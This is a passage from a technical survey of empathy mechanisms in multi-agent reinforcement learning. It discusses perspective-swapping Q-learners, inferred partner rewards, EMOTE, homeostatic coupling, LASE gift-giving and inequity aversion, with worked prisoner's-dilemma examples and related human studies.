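An agent that gives weight to its partner's payoff needs to know what that payoff is. The previous section assumed the agent knows this, but outside a simulation an agent almost never sees another's reward. It sees where the partner goes, what it does and perhaps how it reacts. From this it can work out what it would want in the partner's place, or infer wants that would explain the partner's behaviour. Both are forms of cognitive empathy, so neither makes the agent care about what the partner wants.

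Most of the systems that established these methods date from 2019 to 2024. They are small networks that play simple grid games with partners that follow fixed rules, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### Trading places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, took their inspiration from the golden rule of treating others as one would like to be treated. Their agent is a Q-learner that uses neural networks in place of a table. One network estimates the agent's own future reward. A second network, which chooses the agent's moves, also takes the partner into account. After each move, the agent goes through this routine:

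1. It observes its own reward and corrects the first network, as any Q-learner would.
2. It locates its partner and constructs an imagined state in which the two have swapped positions.
3. It uses the first network to estimate how much reward it could expect from that state. This estimate stands in for the partner's prospects.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own prospects and the stand-in, and corrects the second network towards the result.

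In the notation used here, the average is

(1−λ) × own prospects + λ × own prospects in the partner's place.

Bussmann and colleagues call 1−λ the selfishness parameter. At a selfishness of 1, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner.

Suppose a robot can take a direct route that gives it an expected return of 90 but leaves a cat in a position where the robot itself would expect only 20. A detour gives 80 for the robot and 85 for the cat's position. A selfish robot (λ = 0) takes the direct route. At λ = 0.5, the direct route scores 55 and the detour 82.5, so the robot takes the detour. The detour scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.13.

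The researchers tested a robot and a cat on a small grid. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it kept operating, up to 500 steps, while the cat moved at random. When they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, while a harmed cat was removed from the grid.

The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often. Harming it removed the only danger, so these robots survived longer and learned faster. The agents in Gathering had the same incentive. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

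In another game, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. Each player's first battery was worth 1, and each further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. A player who took all nine would get 5.4, while a split of five and four was worth 7.4 in total. Robots with λ = 0.5 divided the batteries most equally. At λ = 0.75, they collected fewer than the human.

The method relied heavily on code the researchers wrote to swap the robot's and the cat's positions, which worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat. The method also assumes that the partner values everything as the agent does. That is reasonable for collisions, which harm both robots and cats, but not for everything a robot learns to seek.

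### Inferring wants from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this assumption by working backwards from an agent's behaviour to rewards that would explain it. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a network to predict the partner's actions and treated its outputs as the partner's own action values. They then recovered the reward by rearranging the relation that a Q-learner uses:

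partner's reward = value of its action − γ × best value in the next state.

If an action is worth 10 and the best next action is also worth 10, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the partner must have received a reward of 1.

A partner's rewards are hard to infer because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A partner that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. The size of the rewards is also uncertain, so the researchers rescaled the estimates to match the total size of the learner's rewards.

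Their agent also adjusts λ to the situation. For each move, it compares the partner's prospects afterwards with its own and divides the gap by the largest gap that any available move would produce. Calling the result ρ, the weight on the partner's reward is

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(cρ)),

where the designer chooses c, which sets how sharply the weight responds. If a move leaves both agents equally well off, λ is 0.5. It rises when the partner would be worse off and falls when the learner would be. The weight depends on how each agent is faring, not on how the partner has treated the learner.

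The main test was a version of the arcade game Pacman. The learner got 10 points for each pellet, 100 for clearing the board and −500 if the ghost caught it. After eating a power pellet, it could harm the ghost for 50 points. The sympathetic learner harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. The researchers suggest that always avoiding the ghost is an easier policy to learn.

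On the smallest board, with c = 1, λ averaged 0.73 for moves that harmed the ghost and 0.14 for moves that got Pacman killed. The agent had inferred that being harmed was worth −290 to the ghost, so harming it was worth about 0.27 × 50 − 0.73 × 290 = −198 to the agent, despite the 50-point reward. The average of 0.14 is odd because the formula should keep λ between 0.27 and 0.73 when c = 1. The agent's predictions of the available next states were probably inaccurate in those cases.

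The inferred rewards were also unreliable. On a larger board, the learner estimated that an ordinary step was worth −224 to the ghost and being harmed only −150, which makes little sense for a ghost that spends most of its time chasing Pacman. The learner's restraint may therefore depend less on an accurate picture of the ghost than the results suggest. In another game, the learner could open a door to give its partner access to a pellet, but it inferred that the partner disliked the open door, apparently because the benefit came only later.

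### Reading the partner through one's own values

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. Its example is someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice, watching another person enjoy liquorice. The watcher can understand the other person's pleasure by imagining the liquorice as chocolate.

The learner does this with what the researchers call an Imagination Network. Suppose the learner wants green pellets and its partner wants red ones. The partner sees a red pellet to its left and a green one below, and goes left. In the partner's place, the learner would go down. The Imagination Network alters the scene until the learner's own best move matches the partner's, here by swapping the two colours. The learner then reads off the value it would give to going left in the altered scene and uses this as the partner's value. Training minimises

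(1−δ) × mismatch in the predicted action + δ × change to the scene,

so the network alters no more than it needs to. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. Because the estimates come from the learner's own values, they are on the same scale as its rewards. This also narrows down the many rewards that could explain the same behaviour.

Two adversarial games tested whether this kind of empathy restrains a learner that has reasons to attack. The learner got 20 points for each of its pellets and 30 for collecting them all, which counted as a win. If the partner came within one square, it could harm the learner, who then lost 50 points, and the game ended. The learner could step on a button to reverse the danger for a limited time, during which it earned 10 points for harming the partner. In the first game the partner also collected pellets, while in the second it only hunted the learner.

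The rates below come from the 2024 version by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues. All the learners except the selfish one used the adjustable weight from the Pacman study, but they differed in how they estimated the partner's values. For the learner in the last row, the designers replaced the Imagination Network with a rule that swapped the pellet colours and hid the button.

| Learner | Game 1: harmed partner | Game 1: won | Game 2: harmed partner | Game 2: won |
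|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 50% | 46% | 29% | 73% |
| Earlier inference method | 45% | 26% | 12% | 31% |
| EMOTE, altering one feature at a time | 24% | 40% | 10% | 44% |
| EMOTE, altering the whole scene | 17% | 41% | 12% | 47% |
| Hand-written rule | 10% | 34% | 3% | 33% |

Empathy made the learner less harmful, even though it was rewarded for doing harm and its partner kept attacking. In the first game, EMOTE reduced the harm rate by half or more and lowered the win rate by only five or six percentage points, well within the margins of error, which reach 15 points. In the second game, the harm rate also fell by more than half, but the win rate dropped by 26 to 29 points.

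Restraint may have lowered the win rate more in the second game because the partner only hunted, so the learner gained more by disabling it. The win rate doesn't show how much danger restraint added, because a learner could fail to win either by being caught or by running out of time. The hand-written rule produced the least harm, but also fewer wins than EMOTE in both games.

The earlier method did badly in the first game because it failed to infer that the partner minded being harmed. EMOTE did infer this, and it partly inferred how the button changed the balance of power. When the button was off and the partner was the hunter, the Imagination Network usually altered the scene as if the button were on, which would make the learner the hunter.

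The partner in these experiments followed a fixed policy, so it couldn't learn to exploit the learner's restraint or respond by attacking less. The results therefore don't show whether empathy would end a feud between two learners.

### Seeing distress and sharing it

In the games so far, the learner both estimated its partner's values and gave them weight. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) separates the two. Its agents are homeostatic, meaning they try to keep an internal state, here their energy, close to a preferred level. An agent's drive measures how far its energy is from that level, and its reward is how much the drive falls from one step to the next.

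The simplest environment is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. It drops from high to low with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays low until the agent gets food. An episode ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

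The researchers compared four kinds of possessor. One had no information about its partner's energy and no stake in it. Another could observe its partner's energy. A third could not observe it, but its own drive included half of its partner's:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

The fourth had both the observation and the coupling.

With observation alone, the possessor rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short, as they did when it knew nothing about its partner. With coupling, both agents usually kept their energy up and episodes became long. A coupled possessor that couldn't see its partner's energy often passed food, whether or not the partner needed it. Adding observation made it more likely to pass food when the partner's energy was low.

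In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) set the drive at about 0.05 for high energy and 3.00 for low energy. Suppose the agent holding the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the agent eats, its energy stays high. If it passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of a drop in energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Without coupling, it gains nothing by passing the food, so eating is always better, however clearly it sees its partner's need. With coupling, feeding the partner lowers the agent's own drive by about 1.47. For that single step, any coupling weight above 0.1 would make passing the food the better choice.

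Yoshida and Man call this coupling affective empathy. Because the agent's only reward is a reduction in drive, the coupling also works as empathic concern, with λ equal to one third. Other designs could produce affective empathy without empathic concern. An agent that felt its partner's distress only when it saw it could get relief by looking away instead of helping, which these possessors could not do.

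The 2025 study also dropped the assumption that an agent can read its partner's energy directly. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed formula computed from its energy. The possessor learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same decoder to its partner's.

The team tested this on a line of five positions, with the partner at one end and food at the other. The possessor had to fetch food, carry it to the partner and hand it over. Energy fell by 0.003 per step, each meal added 0.1, and the episode ended if either agent's energy differed from its preferred level by more than 1. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived.

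| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes partner only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The ranges cover two versions, in which the possessor received either the raw expression or the decoded energy. A partner that starts at its preferred level and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the possessors that only observed were effectively letting it starve. Coupling made the pair survive about six times as long. Adding observation to coupling appears to lengthen survival further, but the confidence intervals overlap.

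Coupling through an untrained decoder also helped, which surprised the researchers. It possibly helped because even a random decoder's output varies with the partner's energy, so in some runs it may penalise hunger by chance. The intervals of about ±800 steps are consistent with large differences between runs.

In a third environment, both agents moved freely on a two-dimensional field, and an agent with too little energy could not move until the other fed it. Again, only coupled agents learned to help. None of these environments allowed one agent to attack another, so the results show what makes an agent help but don't show what would stop it from retaliating.

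### One's own reward model in place of the partner's

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) applies the golden-rule approach to groups in which every agent learns. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what happened next. It then applies the model to the other agents' experiences to estimate what it would have earned from what happened to them, so it doesn't need to construct an imagined swap. During training, it sees the others' observations and actions but not their rewards.

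The agent then uses these estimates to compute a social preference, a term in its objective that depends on how others are doing. A benevolent agent's objective rises with the others' average outcome, while an inequity-averse agent's objective falls when it is doing worse or better than the others.

In a game called Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, each losing 1 point of reward, to open a door that gives 10 points to every agent standing at it. Selfish learners never pull, because pulling only benefits others. But an agent that has gone through the door can use that experience to recognise the benefit when another agent does so. If two agents are pulling and two are waiting at the door, a third pull raises the others' average reward by 5 points, so a benevolent agent would pull if it weighted that average at least a fifth as much as its own reward.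 The best self-referenced agents reached the maximum group reward of 17 points.

In the game Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Benevolent agents that saw the true rewards collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none. Self-referenced agents with inequity aversion collected about 12% fewer and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

Accurate information about others' rewards also made some agents more aggressive. In Commons Harvest, seven agents share apples that grow back only if they leave some uneaten. An agent loses 1 point when it fires its beam, and an agent hit by the beam loses 50. Inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total fell to −1,935. An agent that dislikes being behind can close the gap by hurting whoever is ahead, and if it sees the true rewards, it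 can see the gap at every step. The self-referenced version kept harvesting, but Mohamed and colleagues had given it a weaker penalty for being behind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the information. Benevolent self-referenced agents doubled the total of ordinary selfish learners, and benevolent agents that saw the true rewards did better still.

An agent can estimate another's rewards accurately and still misjudge what it will earn later. When agents in Clean Up could see only a small window around themselves, their estimates of others' rewards still correlated with the true values at 0.98 or higher. But inequity-averse agents also used their own value estimates to predict others' future rewards, even in parts of the map they had not learned to value. They reacted to inequalities that did not exist, and those without memory of earlier steps stopped collecting apples altogether.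 Agents that used the true rewards with the same forecasts failed in the same way.

### When the partner wants something else

Self-reference gives the partner's correct reward only if both agents value the same events equally. Otherwise, the agent makes a projection error, mistaking its own wants for its partner's. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat would not enjoy.

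Suppose that charging is worth 5 to the robot, that carrying the cat to the charger costs the robot 1, and that this is worth −4 to the cat. The robot assumes the cat feels about charging as it does. At λ = 0.5, it calculates

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2,

and carries the cat to the charger. With the cat's true payoff, the result would be −2.5, and the robot would leave it alone. The error also makes greater concern more harmful. A robot with λ below one sixth would not bother to carry the cat, while one with λ = 0.9 would make considerable sacrifices to do so.

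The cat then scratches. Suppose the robot considers only two explanations, that the cat is hostile or that it is friendly and scratched by accident. If the robot judges scratches the way Mahadew and Shock's agents judged defections at 10% noise, two scratches lower its confidence that the cat is friendly from 95% to 19%. The robot has calculated correctly but left out the true explanation, that the cat is friendly and hates the charger. If it restrains the cat to protect itself, the cat has another reason to fight, and the robot will take the fighting as more evidence of hostility.

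The robot can't learn from more scratches at the charger whether the cat is hostile or only objects to being there. It could find out by leaving the cat alone, because a cat that hates the charger would stop scratching, while a hostile one would continue. An agent that treats every protest as an attack never runs this test.

Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the partner signal when something has gone badly for it, so that the agent can learn where its empathy fails. They also mention a "silver rule", under which the agent projects only its dislikes onto its partner. This would stop the robot from forcing its pleasures on the cat, but it wouldn't protect the cat from things that only cats dislike. Mohamed and colleagues propose that an agent start from its own reward model and correct it by watching what others do. EMOTE does this, but only in terms of things the learner already values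 or fears. Its designers acknowledge that it would model a partner with more complex goals only crudely, and might find no useful comparison if the learner and partner had little in common.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild difference in values by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Clean Up. The self-referenced agents still shared more evenly than those that saw the true rewards, and left the poorest agent better off. However, none of the agents gave more apples to those that valued them more, even when they could see the difference, so the test doesn't show whether projection would mislead an agent that would otherwise act on it. The test also didn't include a case where what rewarded one agent harmed another.

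### What an exploiter can do with the same model

Correcting these errors makes an agent better at both helping its partner and taking advantage of it, because the agent's objective determines how it uses its model of the partner. For example, Morri and colleagues' switching agent uses the same estimate of its partner's payoff to cooperate and to punish.

Suppose a selfish agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma at γ = 0.9. A quarter of its possible partners always cooperate, and the rest use grim trigger. If the agent can't tell them apart and must choose one policy for everyone, it cooperates, because always cooperating earns 30 and always defecting earns 23 on average. If it can recognise each type, it defects only on the partners that always cooperate. Its average payoff rises to 35, and those partners' payoff falls from 30 to 0. They were safer when the agent couldn't identify them,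 because it couldn't defect on them without risking retaliation from the grim-trigger partners.

An agent can likewise use a good model of its partner's feelings to help the partner or exploit it. If it can read hunger from its partner's expression, it knows when to bring food, but also when the partner would accept the worst terms in exchange for food. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing environment, the agent with the food had nothing to gain from exploiting its partner's hunger, because the partner had nothing to trade.

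The partner can also exploit the agent's attempt to understand it, because an agent that responds to signs of distress gives its partner a reason to fake them. Yoshida and Man's agents could not fake distress, since a fixed formula tied their expressions to their energy. A partner that could control its expression would do best to look hungry all the time, and a coupled possessor would keep giving it food and have less for itself.

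## Concern that depends on how the partner behaves

An agent with a fixed empathy weight above 0.4 keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, because nothing the partner does changes the agent's objective. The obvious remedy is conditional concern, which falls when the partner does harm and rises when it helps. A designer then has to decide what counts as harm, how fast concern should fall, and what should restore it.

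### Gifts for unexpected kindness

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built an early agent of this kind, which they called LASE. After each step, the agent gives every other agent a share of the reward it has just received, and what it gives away it loses. The share depends on how much better the partner's move was for the agent than the agent had expected:

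share = (value of the partner's actual move − expected value of its move) / [(N−1) × (best value − worst value)].

Here N is the number of agents, and each value is the agent's estimate of its own future reward. The expected value is the average over all the moves the partner could have made, weighted by the probability the agent assigned to each.

Suppose an agent has one partner, whose kind move is worth 10 to the agent and whose harmful move is worth 4. If the agent thinks both moves are equally likely, it expects 7. A kind move then gives the partner a share of (10−7)/6 = 0.5.

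| Predicted chance of kindness | Expected value | Share after a kind move | Share after a harmful move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

A negative share would mean taking reward from the partner. Kong and colleagues set all negative shares to zero because taking reward from an uncooperative partner is complicated and this kind of competition was not their main interest. The agent therefore stops giving reward to a harmful partner but never takes any away, unlike the agents that learned to punish.

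The agent predicts its partner's move through a form of perspective-taking. One network turns the agent's own view of the game into a guess at what the partner sees, and a second network predicts what an agent with that view would do. Training puts 90% of the weight on matching the partner's actual moves and 10% on keeping the imagined view close to the agent's own.

LASE's gifts change the partner's behaviour. The partner receives part of the agent's reward, so it has a selfish reason to help the agent earn more. The empathy weight λ instead changes the agent's own behaviour, by making it value its partner's payoff.

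### What the gifts do to the prisoner's dilemma

When the only moves are to cooperate or defect, an agent following the formula gives away a fraction 1−q of its reward after its partner cooperates and nothing after its partner defects, where q is the probability the agent gave to its partner cooperating.

Suppose two such agents have been defecting for so long that each fully expects the other to defect. If one cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. But the cooperation was completely unexpected, so the other agent gives all 5 points to the cooperator. Mutual defection is no longer stable, because the agent that cooperated ends up with 5 points instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting.

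Complete cooperation isn't stable either. If each agent is certain that the other will cooperate, neither gives anything, and an agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3. When both cooperate with probability q and predict each other correctly, the gain from cooperating is

q(3−5q) + (1−q)[5(1−q)−1] = 4 − 6q.

The first term covers rounds in which the partner cooperates. If the agent also cooperates, the gifts cancel out and it ends up with 3. If it defects, it keeps only 5q. The second term covers rounds in which the partner defects. The gain is positive when cooperation is rare and falls to zero at q = 2/3, where the two agents would settle.

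Kong and colleagues derived the general version of this rule and simulated it over a wide range of payoffs. Agents reached full cooperation in stag hunts, and in prisoner's dilemmas their probability of cooperating settled above one half. For the payoffs used in the main experiment (T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2), the same calculation gives 83%. The trained agents cooperated about 93% of the time, perhaps because their policies could depend on the last round, which the calculation leaves out.

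Because the rule rewards surprise, a partner that is always kind eventually receives no share. A partner that is kind at random with probability q receives an average share of q(1−q) per round, which peaks at 0.25 when q = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when q = 0.9. The rule therefore gives more to a partner that turns kind after being hostile than to one that has been kind all along, though the consistently kind partner still benefits from whatever cooperation the agent returns.

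### LASE in larger games

Kong and colleagues trained copies of LASE together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and three four-agent games. The four-agent games were a stag hunt, a version of Cleanup without beams, and a snowdrift game in which an agent that clears a pile of snow loses 4 points and everyone gains 6. They compared LASE with selfish learners, inequity-averse agents, agents rewarded for influencing one another, agents trained on the group's total reward, and LIO, which learns how to give incentives.

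LASE came close to the maximum total reward in the stag hunt (20) and the snowdrift game (120). In Cleanup and the Coin Game, it did better than the selfish learners but worse than agents trained on the group's total reward, whose training required access to everyone's rewards. The team also tested LASE in two games with eight agents on larger maps.

| Agents | Cleanup, total reward | Snowdrift, total reward |
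|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |
| Inequity-averse | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| Rewarded for influence | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| LIO | 1.3 | 20.3 |
| Selfish | 0.1 | 135.0 |

LASE's advantage was large in Cleanup and very small in the snowdrift game. If each of the 12 piles of snow was still worth 6 points to every agent, clearing them all would have earned the group 528 points, so even the best method earned less than half of the possible reward.

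In one run of four-agent Cleanup, a single agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples. The other three gave it more of their reward than they gave one another, which narrowed the difference in reward. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, LASE scored 0.80 in Cleanup and the agents trained on the group's total reward scored 0.50. Selfish learners scored 0.82, but they earned almost no reward.

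Two further tests in Cleanup show how LASE treats partners that don't share its design. In the first, one LASE agent played with three fixed partners. One always cleaned, another always collected apples, and the third moved at random. The LASE agent gave the largest gifts to the cleaner, followed by the random player and then the apple collector.

The formula would have given the cleaner nothing if the agent had predicted the cleaner's moves perfectly. The agent's predictions must have stayed uncertain, and its fairness to a loyal partner depended partly on that uncertainty. When Kong and colleagues replaced the predictions with the assumption that every move was equally likely, gifts were 12–54% larger and performance was only slightly worse. This version keeps rewarding a partner no matter how reliable the partner becomes.

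In the second test, one LASE agent trained with three selfish learners. A group of four selfish learners earns almost nothing in this game. The LASE agent's gifts gave one of the selfish learners a reason to clean, and the other three agents then had apples to pick. An agent trained to maximize the group's total reward raised that total to a similar level, but it did all the cleaning itself and got no reward.

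This is good evidence that a giver can avoid doing all the work, at least in Cleanup. But none of the partners attacked the agent or tried to collect gifts without earning them. Kong and colleagues also did not test how two LASE agents recover from a mistaken defection.

### Aversion to inequality

Concern can also depend on how much each agent has received, as it did for the inequity-averse agents of Mohamed and colleagues. The idea comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it to learning agents in 2018, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In its simplest form for two players, the agent's objective is

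own payoff − a × (amount it is behind) − b × (amount it is ahead).

The number a measures something like envy, and b something like guilt. At the standard payoffs, an agent values defecting on a cooperator at 5 − 5b and mutual cooperation at 3, so it prefers to cooperate when b is at least 0.4. If its partner defects, the agent values cooperating at −5a and defecting at 1, so it defects whatever the values of a and b.

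This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which no fixed λ does at the standard payoffs. A constant defector can't exploit the agent for long, but mutual defection is still a hostile equilibrium. It gives both players 1, so there is no inequality to reduce and neither player has a reason to switch to cooperation.

Envy also makes trust harder. With a = b = 0.6, an agent must be 80% sure that its partner will cooperate before it will cooperate itself, compared with 50% without envy (a = 0). In games where agents can attack each other, envy can lead to violence, as it did in Commons Harvest.

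*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines a dislike of inequality with concern for the partner. The work went online in July 2026, but its header gives a 2022 conference, so its results belong with the older ones. In the notation used here, the objective is

[(1−λ) × (own reward)^ρ + λ × (partner's reward)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1, this is the familiar weighted sum. As ρ falls, the objective depends more on the smaller reward. The next table applies three objectives to single rounds at the standard payoffs. The first two use λ = 0.7, and the second also uses ρ = 0.2. The researchers chose these values for Cleanup.

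| Outcome | Concern alone | Concern and fairness | Inequity aversion, a = b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent defects on a cooperator | 1.5 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Agent cooperates with a defector | 3.5 | 0.84 | −3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With concern alone, the agent cooperates with everyone. Adding fairness makes it defect against a partner it expects to defect (1 instead of 0.84), though a 5% chance that the partner will cooperate is enough for it to try cooperating.

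This protection depends on applying the formula one round at a time. The researchers applied it to total future reward, because agents in their games receive rewards at different times. When the formula is applied this way, an agent with these settings maximizes its objective over a long game against a constant defector by cooperating about three quarters of the time. It earns about 0.25 per round and its partner about 4. This unequal outcome maximizes the objective because the partner's gain is so much larger than the agent's loss. A lower ρ or a lower λ would make the agent give up less.

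The team tested the method on pairs of identical agents. In their harder version of Cleanup, attempts to clean failed half the time. They trained each method ten times, for 50,000 episodes per run. In the shared-reward baseline, each agent learned from the pair's average reward.

| Agents | Total reward per step | Equality of reward | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
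| Shared reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

Agents that shared the reward did almost as much cleaning in total, but one of them did all of it. Inequity-averse agents shared the apples fairly evenly, mostly because the one that didn't clean left some for the other. The researchers also varied the two parts of the objective separately. More concern led to more cleaning, while more fairness led the agents to divide the cleaning and the apples more evenly without changing the total amount of cleaning. With an extremely high λ, equality dropped sharply.

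In Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten, agents with the combined objective earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents with shared reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. These figures come from a single random seed. Concern mattered more than fairness here, because even selfish agents divided the apples almost equally while they used them up.

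The agents also had to know one another's rewards, and none of them faced an exploiter. The researchers say one limitation is that their agents seldom punish free riders.

### One mistaken defection

Conditional concern protects an agent by letting it stop cooperating. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has lost concern for its partner defects, and the partner sees the same move it would see in retaliation. If the agent lost concern by mistake, the partner now has a genuine reason to lose concern too.

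A simple model shows how this can develop. Agents A and B each start with λ = 0.6 and cooperate whenever their λ is at least 0.4. After each round, an agent moves its λ a fraction s of the way towards 0.6 if its partner cooperated, or towards 0 if its partner defected. The model ignores the fact that when λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the payoffs alone would favour cooperating with a partner expected to defect. If s = 0.4 and A defects by accident in round 1, B's λ falls from 0.6 to 0.36, so B defects in round 2.

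| Round | λ of A | λ of B | Moves (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | D (accident), C | 5, 0 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.360 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 0.456 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | 0.456 | 0.274 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 5 | 0.274 | 0.404 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 6 | 0.404 | 0.242 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 7 | 0.242 | 0.385 | D, D | 1, 1 |

At first the agents take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. But each defection reduces the partner's concern by more than the next cooperative move restores. By round 7, B's λ is too low for B to cooperate, and both defect. From then on, each sees only defection, and both agents' λ falls towards zero. Unlike two tit-for-tat players, these agents don't start alternating again if noise produces a single cooperative move, because that raises λ from zero only to 0.24.

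As in the earlier spirals of suspicion, each agent responds to what its partner actually did, although each started with more than enough concern to cooperate without any threat. If λ had been fixed at 0.6, the accident would have lowered B's score by 3 points in one round and had no further effect.

### Slower changes, floors and renewed offers

The outcome depends heavily on s, the speed at which concern changes, as the next table shows for the same model. The third column is the number of rounds in which a constant defector gets 5 before the agent stops cooperating. The last column is the number of cooperative moves in a row the agent must see before its λ rises from zero back to 0.4.

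| Speed s | After one accident | Rounds lost to a constant defector | Moves needed to restore concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Cooperation continues | 4 | 11 |
| 0.3 | Cooperation continues | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | Permanent mutual defection | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | Endless alternation | 1 | 1 |

Slow changes in λ let the agents keep cooperating after an accidental defection, and a constant defector gains little from the delay. But slow changes also have two less obvious drawbacks. The agents need much longer to recover if a feud starts, and they tolerate a partner that occasionally defects on purpose. At s = 0.1, a partner can defect every fourth round forever without pushing the agent's λ below 0.4. The partner's payoff then averages 3.5 per round and the agent's 2.25. The agent sees the same moves from this partner as from one that defects by accident every fourth round, so it can't refuse to cooperate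 with one without also refusing the other.

Kong and colleagues leave smoothing LASE's gifts over time for future work, though their Coin Game results gave them a practical reason to consider it. When agents had to guess what their partners saw, the average gift was 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.19. When the agents received their partners' actual observations, the standard deviation fell to 0.05. Much of the variation in generosity thus came from the agents' uncertainty, and a partner would have seen gifts shrink for no reason it could identify. The nearest test of slower changes comes from Mahadew and Shock, whose agents cooperated much more when they revised their model of the partner less often, although these revisions changed the agents' beliefs about a partner rather than the weight they gave to its payoff.

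A floor stops concern from falling to zero. In this model, an agent with a floor of 0.4 or higher cooperates with everyone, so a constant defector can exploit it. With a floor of 0.3, the agent still defects against a constant defector. This floor also prevents the slide in the trace above, but the agents then alternate endlessly between defecting and cooperating. They stay close enough to cooperation for a friendly move to work, but one of them has to make it at the right time.

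That leaves renewed offers, in which an agent occasionally cooperates even though its current concern is too low. With a floor of 0.3 and s = 0.4, two offers in a row are enough to end mutual defection. The first raises the partner's concern, λ, to 0.42, so the partner cooperates in the next round. The agent makes its second offer in that same round, after which both agents' λ is above 0.4 and both keep cooperating. With no floor, an agent whose partner has lost all concern must cooperate six times in a row, because the partner starts cooperating only in the fourth round and the agent's own concern then takes three rounds to recover.

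The agent loses little by making offers to a partner that never responds. If it makes two offers in every 20 rounds to a constant defector, it averages 0.9 per round instead of 1, and the defector averages 1.4. A partner that understood the schedule could wait for the offers and give nothing back, but it would do better by accepting them and earning 3 per round.

Earlier experiments support parts of this. Generous tit-for-tat offers cooperation at random, and the switching agents return to cooperation after a fixed punishment. LASE gets a similar effect by giving its largest gifts for the kindness it least expects. But LASE has not faced this test, and the other agents have no empathy weight, so the numbers above illustrate how the three repairs could work together and are not evidence of how trained agents would behave. A learner might also discover that its partner's concern recovers after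 a fixed number of friendly moves, and exploit the partner again each time.

### People who feel empathy for a defector

In *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma* (Batson and Moran, 1999), 60 undergraduate women played a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Those induced to feel empathy for the other player cooperated more.

In a follow-up, *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, Batson and Ahmad (2001) again recruited 60 undergraduate women, but told each before she chose that the other player had already defected. A self-interested player then has no reason to cooperate, because she can't influence a move that has already happened and there is no later round. Of the women induced to feel empathy, 45% cooperated, compared with 5% of those who were not.

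Mistaken fear can't explain the difference, because every participant knew about the defection. The hope of a reward in later rounds can't explain it either. The result fits the idea that at least some participants still gave weight to the other person's payoff after being treated badly. At the standard payoffs used here, a λ of 0.2 would be enough for someone to cooperate with a known defector, though the women may have faced different payoffs.

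The experiment provides less evidence about feuds. More than half of the women who felt empathy still defected. All 60 participants were young women at university, and with so few of them, the exact size of the difference is uncertain. None had to decide whether to cooperate again after being exploited. The researchers also induced the empathy, so it didn't have to develop from the other player's behaviour. In LASE, by contrast, a harmful move by the partner stops the gift.

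In *The benefits of empathy*, Rumble, Van Lange and Parks (2010) examined "negative noise", in which a person's behaviour turns out less cooperative than intended, as when a traffic jam makes someone late for a meeting. This noise reduced cooperation, but not when empathy motivated people to cooperate. They suggest that empathy leads people to do a little more for their partner than strict reciprocity requires, which makes up for the occasional accident.

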